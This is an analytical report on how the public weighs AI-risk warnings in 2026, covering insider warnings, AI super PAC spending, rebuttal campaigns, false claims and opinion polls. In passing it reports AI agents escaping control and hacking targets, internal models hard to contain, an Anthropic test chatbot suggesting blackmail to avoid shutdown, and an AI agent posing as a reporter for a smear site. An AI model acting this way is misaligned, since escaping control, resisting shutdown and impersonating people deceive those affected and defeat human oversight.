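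An engineer might sincerely warn of a danger that doesn't exist, perhaps because all of her colleagues believe in it. So a listener who becomes convinced that a warning isn't marketing should lower their estimate of the false alarm rate, but not to zero.

The polls provide little evidence about which reaction is more common. Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do and are more likely to call the risks very serious, so the more distrustful party is also the more worried one. But Democrats may be worried because they expect companies to misuse AI, regardless of what the companies say about it. Republicans may also have taken their view from Trump, who said in September that the concerns were exaggerated. General trust in science seems to make little difference to how risky people think AI is. In the Wisconsin survey, people with a high regard for science as an institution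 were twice as likely as those with a low regard to see AI as very beneficial (37 to 18 percent), but about as likely to see it as very risky (48 to 53 percent).

Researchers could find out more by showing people the same warning and varying who gives it, for example a chief executive, an engineer who has resigned, or a professor with no money in the industry. They should also ask participants how likely each messenger would be to give the warning if there were no danger. If people update their beliefs as Bayes' theorem describes, the messenger they think least likely to give a false alarm should change their minds most.

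### The insiders' warnings of 2026

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September is more convincing than an executive's general remark about danger, because a slowdown would cost his company money. The cost is smaller than it looks, though, because he wanted his rivals to slow down too, and a leading company may not mind if everyone does. He also lost nothing by asking. An executive who stopped a profitable project without waiting for rivals would give much better evidence that he was afraid.

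Altman and Musk agreed with him, but a listener shouldn't count their agreement as two more independent warnings. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. A warning that is twice as likely when the danger is real, as in the woman's first case, doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Three such warnings, if independent, would raise them to 8 to 9, or 47 percent. But the later warnings add much less if all three men gain from making AI sound powerful, or if two of them are only repeating the third. Additional signatures on the July letter also add much less, because the judgements of the 1,200 employees who signed it aren't independent.

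It is hard to see the signature of Meta's chief scientist as part of the company's marketing, because Meta's chief executive came out against a coordinated slowdown two months after he signed. The chief scientist may still be wrong, and he signed a request for tools that could slow AI down, which is much milder than a warning that AI could kill everyone.

Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that he was promoting the company. But a single resignation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large company nearly always has somebody who is frightened enough to leave. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees where there is no danger at all, and each person has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning with a public warning. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

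$$1-0.998^{1000}\approx 86\%.$$

Knowing what share of employees are worried is therefore more useful than knowing that one of them resigned. Axios came closer to reporting that share on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

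The employees' fears are stronger evidence than a chief executive's speech for two reasons. The staff have already tested the models they fear, so they know something that outsiders don't. The fears are also unlikely to be advertising, because a company loses sales when it can't release its best model. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. If either company does so at real cost to itself, that will be better evidence than anything its leaders have said.

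There are also reasons for caution. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. People who already feared AI may have been more likely to join a company such as Anthropic, which often talks about safety. The report also said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which might appeal to investors. The report as a whole might not persuade someone who already thought the warnings were a sales pitch.

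The best way around the problem is to rely less on judging people's motives. Nobody has to trust Amodei to find out whether a swarm of AI agents attacked targets it shouldn't have, because the owners of those targets can check. If outside testers could repeat the companies' internal tests and publish the results, people wouldn't need to guess how often insiders give false alarms.

### How AI compares with four older disputes

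Experts have disagreed with part of the public or with an industry over climate change, tobacco, vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food. These disputes differ from the one over AI, and from one another, in ways that affect which lessons campaigners and their opponents can draw from them.

| | AI | Climate change | Tobacco | Vaccines | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm a forecast or measured? | Catastrophe is a forecast; some harms are measured | Both | Measured | Measured | Measured, with little sign of harm from eating it |
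| Do experts agree? | On the need for safety research more than on the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Do experts worry more than the public? | Depends on the outcome | Yes | Yes, when the dispute began | No, they worry less | No, they worry less |
| Do the warners work for the industry? | Many do | Few do | Few did in public | Few do | Few do |
| Are the parties divided? | Little in 2025, more in 2026 | Very | Much less | More since the pandemic | Little |

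#### Forecasts and measurements

Lessons from tobacco and vaccines apply less well to warnings about extinction from AI. Doctors could count the smokers who died of lung cancer, and researchers can follow millions of vaccinated people to see whether they fall ill, but the AI warnings concern an event that hasn't happened. Lessons about correcting false claims are especially hard to apply, because nobody yet knows which forecasts are wrong.

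Climate change is a closer match because its worst effects are also in the future. But climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, and AI forecasters have no record as good. Lessons from other disputed sciences apply much better to AI harms that have already happened, such as the hacking by escaped AI agents in summer 2026.

#### Expert agreement

AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the results of the experiments on climate change and vaccines apply less to claims about that danger than to narrow claims, such as the need for more safety research.

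The older disputes are also a poor guide to where AI experts will end up. Evidence that tobacco was harmful grew until hardly any independent scientist doubted it, while years of research on GM food satisfied most scientists that the approved products were as safe to eat as other food. Comparing AI with only one of these cases means assuming from the start that the warnings about AI are right (tobacco) or wrong (GM food).

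#### Who worries more

Telling people what experts think should make them more worried about climate change and tobacco but less worried about vaccines and GM food, because experts are less worried about those two than the public is. Public concern, whether or not it is justified, can slow acceptance of a technology. Walter and colleagues give GM food and COVID-19 vaccines as examples.

Telling people what experts think about AI could raise or lower their concern, depending on the outcome in question, which makes the climate experiments less transferable. An AI company could honestly use the same kind of message that defenders of GM food use if it chose the right survey question. Vaccines also show that experts can be calm and alarmed about the same subject, since doctors who tell parents not to fear the measles vaccine also tell them to fear measles.

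#### Warnings from inside the industry

AI differs most from the other four on this point. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the danger of their products, so smokers could simply discount whatever the industry said. Applying the same rule to AI would mean discounting both Amodei's warnings and Zuckerberg's reassurances. Lessons about exposing who funds doubt therefore apply much less to AI, because the industry also funds some of the warnings.

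The dispute over vaccines may be a more useful comparison, since opponents also accuse vaccine scientists of being motivated by money. The Annenberg Public Policy Center lists this accusation against scientists who work on childhood vaccines among the attacks made without evidence. Yet in February 2026, 54 percent of Americans agreed that vaccine scientists are trustworthy, almost the same as the 55 percent for scientists in general, according to the center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026). Fifty-five percent trusted vaccine scientists to be open about who pays for their work, compared with 57 percent for medical scientists.

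Such attacks may still do harm. The share of Americans who call scientists in general trustworthy fell from 67 percent in February 2023 to 55 percent three years later, and attacks on vaccine scientists may have lowered trust in all scientists. AI scientists are also more vulnerable to similar attacks than vaccine scientists. In 2024, 59 percent of people thought AI scientists' work causes unintended consequences, compared with 31 percent for vaccine science. And many AI researchers have a financial interest in AI, so pointing this out isn't misinformation.

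#### Party division

Campaigners have reason to fear that Republicans will reject climate messages just because Democrats accept them. In 2025 this concern hardly applied to AI, since the gap between liberals and conservatives was less than a quarter of the one for climate science, but it is beginning to apply more. Americans also grew further apart on global warming over time, as one study cited by Walter and colleagues shows for 2001 to 2010, so the small gap on AI in 2025 did not mean that it would stay small.

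The division over AI may take a different form, however. Liberals trust climate scientists and distrust oil companies, and these attitudes are easy to reconcile because the scientists and the companies say different things. In 2025, liberals still rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did, and Democrats now distrust AI companies more than Republicans do, but AI scientists and companies have often given the same warning. A Democrat who went by trust alone might believe Bengio and doubt Amodei, though both signed the same one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023.

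## Rebuttal campaigns and false claims about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Seth Baum suggested in 2018 that AI companies might pay to spread doubt about AI risk, though he knew of no company buying advertisements to do it. By 2026, AI executives and investors had put well over $100 million into politics. But many of the advertisements they paid for never mentioned AI, and one leading AI company was funding the other side.

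### Four messages against the warnings

Rebuttals to the warnings mostly use four messages. Each contains a forecast or a value judgement, which nobody can refute from the record, but the messages often come with factual claims that anyone can check.

| Message | Forecast | Value judgement | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is science fiction | AI won't cause a catastrophe | None | Whether AI systems have already escaped control |
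| Regulation will hand the lead to China | Safety laws will cost the US its lead | Losing the lead is worse than the risk | Whether China pays for opposition to AI in the US |
| The warners are a funded sect | None | They are fanatics | Who funds them and arranges their publicity |
| The benefits are too large to delay | AI will bring enormous benefits | They justify the risk | What benefits AI has brought so far |

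President Trump and David Sacks have dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. They may be right, and people can agree with them without being paid by the industry. The science YouTuber Hank Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, had sponsored an episode of his show. But agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control in summer 2026, so it is false to add that AI systems have never done so.

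The argument about China appeared in the launch statement of Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Whether a law would do that depends on how much it delays American companies. Requiring them to publish their safety plans would delay them little, while a ban on superintelligence could set them back years unless China adopted one too. Even if Sacks is right that China is six to nine months behind, the size of that lead doesn't show how much of it a particular law would use up.

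Some investors have also suggested that China pays Americans to oppose data centres. On the "All-In" podcast, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was "starting to feel or seem like" the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the theory spread among wealthy investors "despite a lack of evidence", and that the investors couldn't directly link opponents of their projects to China. WNYC adds that Chinese influence isn't completely absent from the American debate, so the idea is worth investigating. Baker presented it as a hunch, and repeating it as an established fact misleads people.

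The claim that rich people fund the warnings is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, over about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading influential institutions that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. But rich people also fund many of the rebuttals, and funding the warnings doesn't make the donors a sect or the warnings false.

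Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led to more specific accusations. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared AI since before he worked in the industry, and that an organised group had helped to stage his announcement. Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt. The outlet Pirate Wires then reported, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm called DEY. had booked Coxon's interviews, though Coxon had denied working with outside organisations. SmokingJoe copied that report to an online forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). Booking records could settle whether the firm was involved. If it was, Coxon misled people about his publicity, but that wouldn't show he misled them about AI.

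Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accuses the wider AI safety field of being "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". One of its examples is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. Readers can verify the collaboration, but it is poor evidence of partisanship, because RAND has taken government money under presidents of both parties.

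Leading the Future's launch statement also objected to policies that would "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". That phrase doesn't specify a benefit or a date, so it can't be checked. Researchers could test a narrower claim, such as one about how many lives a medical AI has saved, but people would still disagree about how much risk to accept in return.

### The two political networks

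Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws on AI. The Washington Post said the group's goal was "to quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity, according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Its rival, Public First, started some months later and supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

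The networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the sums each side spent on him. The donations in the table come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation. The fundraising totals come from *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). The general election figures come from *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

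| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders: $125 million together | Anthropic: $40 million |
| Money raised | $140 million by October 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
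| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that needn't name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| General election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Stan. That is a large sum for one industry, but only about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on such races, by the count in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

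Other AI groups also took part. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backs, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

#### What the networks don't disclose

Leading the Future's filings make it hard to see who did the work it paid for. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through one new Delaware company, and Think Big reported spending $21.3 million through another, for work ranging from consulting to making advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May that this breaks the rules on naming suppliers. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. Bot Mutiny notes that the FEC doesn't have enough members in office to act on the complaint.

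Public First's funding is harder to trace because Public First Action, the nonprofit that raises most of it, doesn't have to identify its donors. Anthropic has disclosed donating $40 million, which leaves at least another $40 million from others. Anthropic stipulated that its donations can't pay for election work, according to The Intercept's analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But if Anthropic's money covers a group's other costs, the group can spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

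The donors on both sides could profit from the policies they support. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which would have lower costs under light regulation. Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks technology companies' political spending, mentions critics who think Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business.

Both networks have also described their work in flattering terms. In July, a spokesman for Leading the Future said it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency super PACs, which Leading the Future copied, give fairly small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. That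 rewards friendly politicians and improves the super PACs' record of backing winners, but it doesn't show that their money decided any races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns that promoted or opposed candidates, and found that the AI industry's advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called the Republican Chris Gober in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

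Public First's super PACs did the same thing. In Texas they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, and their advertisements seemed to favour or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already reported in April that AI super PACs were running advertisements in the state that did not mention AI.

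Think Big's advertisement against Bores also didn't mention AI, although the dispute was about a strict AI law he had co-authored. It accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration agency. *The Influence Machine* points out that Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a backer of Leading the Future, the network that includes Think Big and opposes strict AI laws.

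Bores lost the primary in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million that the two networks spent on him, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan's figures imply slightly more spending on Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The networks may have avoided mentioning AI because it was unpopular. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants tougher rules, commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will.

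Candidates were much more willing to raise the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about AI or holding technology companies to account. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned the big technology companies. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, so it has an interest in a high count. Some ads warned of AI's dangers, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington.

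This makes it risky to apply findings from the experiments on climate rebuttals to the advertising of 2026. Participants in those experiments read a petition or a tweet that directly attacked climate science or policy. Someone could have watched dozens of advertisements like those for McAdams and Gober without hearing any argument about whether AI is dangerous.

### Paid creators and an automated news site

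WIRED reported that Build American AI, an ally of Leading the Future, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which retells that report, says the suggested topics included risks to jobs, data privacy and national security.

Influencers should tell their followers when they are paid, even when what they say is true, because people judge an advertisement differently from a personal opinion. Hidden payments were common in the 2026 campaigns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026).

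Groups that warn about AI pay creators too, and those creators should be just as open with their viewers about the money. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

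In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from Michael Chen, a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, asking for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. The questions were loaded, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was an AI agent and that the site published articles attacking the AI industry's critics.

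Acutus had published 94 articles since late December, and a detection tool classified 69 percent of them as entirely machine-generated, according to Tom's Hardware. Such tools make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. Other people had also dealt with Chen, and PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email he sent in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

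It is much less clear who was behind the site. Johnston wrote that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it" and found links to Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and the company hadn't answered his questions when he published. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) again connected the site to a public relations firm. A connection to a firm doesn't show which of its clients, if any, paid for the work. Johnston's phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" is also imprecise, because the large donations Koltai reports came from OpenAI's president and his wife, not the company.

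The evidence for a fake activist account is weaker. *Bleeding the Future*, a page by QuitGPT, the campaigners who organised a boycott of ChatGPT, alleges that Leading the Future ran an X account called "Jonathan Doomer" to make activists seem to support political violence. QuitGPT cites a post by the Midas Project, another critic of the industry. The claim remains an allegation until independent evidence shows who controlled the account.

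### False and overstated warnings

QuitGPT's page also begins with the false claim that "ChatGPT & Palantir built a SuperPAC". ChatGPT is a product and can't donate. A few lines later, the page correctly lists the backers as individuals, including Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The early list of signatories included people who hadn't signed, among them Yann LeCun, who publicly denied signing, and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute removed the false names and tightened its checks. Many prominent researchers had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, but the false names gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the whole list. The Oregon Petition against climate science also had false signatures. In May 2023, the Center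 for AI Safety avoided the problem by confirming the signatories of its own statement.

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for stopping it from attacking its targets. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had meant a thought experiment. The story reasonably illustrates how an AI might pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted, but citing it as something that happened is misinformation. Campaigners now have little reason to do that, because the hacking by AI agents in summer 2026 gives them real examples.

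Campaigners have also misquoted surveys. In a widely watched 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They were citing a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, but only 162 of its 738 respondents answered that question. The question also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, which humanity could survive. Other respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and their median estimate was 5 percent.

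Statements can also mislead without being false. At the fellowship event in Berkeley, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video he had made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He had based the new word on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but people who saw only the title could easily have thought an AI had killed someone. Creators who are paid by the view, or who want an audience, have a strong incentive to write such titles.

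### How far this resembles tobacco

AI's defenders have used some of the same methods as tobacco companies. They have attacked critics' motives and paid for messages through groups with neutral-sounding names. If Johnston's suspicions are right, somebody connected with the industry also paid for a fake newsroom. But Public First also keeps many of its donors secret, and campaigners of every kind use concealed funding. These methods alone therefore don't make the AI industry equivalent to the tobacco industry.

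The AI networks' message is quite different from the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies wanted people to believe that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking was dangerous, and an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". The AI networks often don't mention the science in their advertisements. Leading the Future has mainly tried to elect politicians who will regulate lightly, which is ordinary lobbying with an unusually large budget. The people who do dispute the danger, such as Sacks and Trump, mostly do so under their own names.

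They also have more real disagreement to point to than tobacco executives did. An investor can truthfully say that AI experts are divided over extinction, but by the late 1960s it was misleading to tell the public that scientists were divided over smoking.

Baum expected a company's leaders to share an interest in doubt about AI risk, but OpenAI's leaders have taken different positions. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Brockman helped fund the network that fights strict regulation. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan. Anthropic has paid millions to a group that wants more regulation of the AI industry, whereas no tobacco company did anything similar in the 1950s.

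The tobacco case was so damning because the companies' internal documents contradicted their public reassurances. Nobody has produced such documents about AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have tested powerful models that they haven't released to the public. If either company hid alarming results while paying people to say the danger was imaginary, the comparison with tobacco would be fair.

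## What people believe about AI risk after hearing both sides

In September 2026, Americans heard both the warnings and the rebuttals. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown, President Trump called such concerns exaggerated, and the press reported how AI agents had hacked other companies over the summer. Polls from that autumn show what people believed after hearing some mixture of this news. A few researchers have also given people arguments from both sides and recorded their views afterwards.

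### Opinion in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed.

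Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent may well be concerned that AI "could potentially" cause one, so the 73 percent don't all expect it to happen. Politico's poll came closer to measuring how large people think the risk is. The London firm Public First (not the American political network of the same name) questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A "moderate" risk might mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. But the 17 percent are far more pessimistic than the median AI researcher, who in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 percent.

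In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent thought the leaders say it to market their products.

Most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, but the share depended on which answers the polls offered. The table adds results from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll, and from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

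| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64 percent "too fast" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, ended 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55 percent good, 13 percent bad |
| Politico, 2,064 adults, 13 to 15 September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits? | 48 percent pause, 31 percent continue |
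| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Which of four options should US companies choose? | 47 percent slow down, 30 percent stop until someone can evaluate safety |

The most popular answer in Quinnipiac's poll was to slow down, an option Politico's poll didn't offer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's 48 percent is therefore not evidence that people support a permanent halt or that most oppose slowing down.

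The size of the gap between the parties also depends on the question. Members of both parties see some risk, but Democrats are more likely to choose the strongest answer. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In July, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans thought AI at least "somewhat" risky for society. YouGov's 24-point gap in September was in the share who called the risks "very serious".

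#### Looking for the cause

These polls can't show whether the warnings caused the concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of people had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development, but people who were already worried may be more likely to follow such news.

Comparing polls over time helps a little. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was little changed from March, before most of the year's warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so if the two samples were the same size, the margin on the change is

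$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2 \text{ points,}$$

and the rise could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little sign that the September warnings changed people's general view of AI. Fear of extinction may have grown more, since neither of these questions was about it. But even a large jump in September would be hard to explain, because Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and new details of the hacking all reached the public within a few weeks.

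### Hearing the case for and against regulation

In a University of Maryland study, 1,202 adults read briefings on proposed AI laws, judged arguments for and against them, and then said which proposals they favoured. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments to make sure they were the strongest available. The study ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, and its results appear in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

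The main proposals covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, banking and health care. Between 59 and 69 percent of participants found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found each argument in favour convincing. At the end, 79 percent wanted the government to test such AI before anyone could use it, 78 percent wanted audits of AI already in use, and 74 percent wanted companies to disclose, if the government asked, how they had trained it.

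Many people must have accepted an objection and supported the law anyway. If 69 percent found the strongest objection convincing and 79 percent supported testing, the overlap was at least

$$69 + 79 - 100 = 48 \text{ percent.}$$

So nearly half or more of the participants agreed with a rebuttal without changing sides. A campaign that measured its success by how many people found its arguments convincing would have badly overestimated its effect on their policy choices.

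The study can't show whether hearing both sides raised or lowered support, because it had no comparison group that skipped the arguments. Participants came from opt-in panels, and only 7.9 percent of those invited responded. The main proposals were about biased or insecure software, not extinction. The most relevant proposal for people who worry about AI escaping control was a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control. Seventy-four percent supported it after 60 to 64 percent had found the arguments against it convincing, down from 81 percent support in 2024.

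*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a larger international study, found a similar preference for safety. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. After receiving a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The researchers randomly varied whether each regulation put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. This method, called a *conjoint experiment*, can isolate the effect of each feature.

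People chose regulations that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that put innovation first. This 12-point difference was about four times the difference made by either of the other two features. It was smaller in India and not statistically significant in China. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, but left-right ideology made no clear difference. Regulations that put innovation first still received average ratings above the middle of the scale, so choosing safety doesn't mean people are indifferent to innovation.

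Pollsters can get much higher figures by leaving out the opposing case. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked questions with and without opposing arguments in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84 percent agreed with a statement that AI poses a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should address it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. When questions included arguments from both supporters and critics, 65 percent supported formal safety reviews, 59 percent government testing and 55 percent shared international standards.

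Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the critics' arguments. People can easily agree that there should be an off switch, but a government review involves a real institution, which they may distrust. To measure the arguments' effect, researchers would have to run a survey experiment that presents the same proposal with and without them.

### The argument about China

When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and the American lead in AI, most choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos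 poll, 73 percent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to keep its lead over other countries, and 23 percent thought the opposite.

The China argument still has some force. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. In AIPI's survey, 71 percent cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving America's strategic advantage than about giving developers freedom to innovate. People seem to want both safety and the lead, so a question that makes them choose may make their preference look more settled than it is. A vague possibility of falling behind also sounds much less serious than a threat like a Chinese cyberattack that American systems can't stop.

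The critics' argument that China would carry on without restrictions may work better against an international agreement than against a domestic law. In AIPI's survey, shared international standards had less support than formal safety reviews or government testing. Republicans supported the international standards by 49 to 33 percent, compared with 66 to 18 percent for formal safety reviews at home. But these are different policies, and Republicans may distrust international agreements for other reasons.

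In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes stopping states from regulating AI. Voters read quotations without the speakers' names. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks that the country must cut red tape to help its companies win, and 21 percent disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI developers need to cultivate moral discernment.

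It is unfair to compare support for moral discernment, which hardly anyone opposes, with support for cutting red tape, which is a policy with opponents. A fairer comparison is between Sacks and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who said that AI works against "the working man". Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley.

### Promises of benefits and safety

In early 2026 Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communication, tested some of the AI industry's favourite arguments on 2,004 British adults (*Persuasion with Precision*, 2026). A random sixth read nothing, and the others each read one of five messages of about 150 words in favour of AI. Everyone then said whether they supported increasing the use of AI in Britain.

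| Message | Supported more use of AI | Found the message believable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 percent | |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48 percent | 56 percent |
| AI can make us all better off | 46 percent | 43 percent |
| AI will improve public services | 56 percent | 64 percent |
| AI will improve everyday life | 52 percent | 57 percent |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45 percent | 63 percent |

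Only the message about public services had a statistically significant effect. Participants who liked it mostly mentioned the National Health Service, especially shorter waiting times. With about 330 people in each group, chance alone could produce differences of nearly eight points, so the message about everyday life may have worked too.

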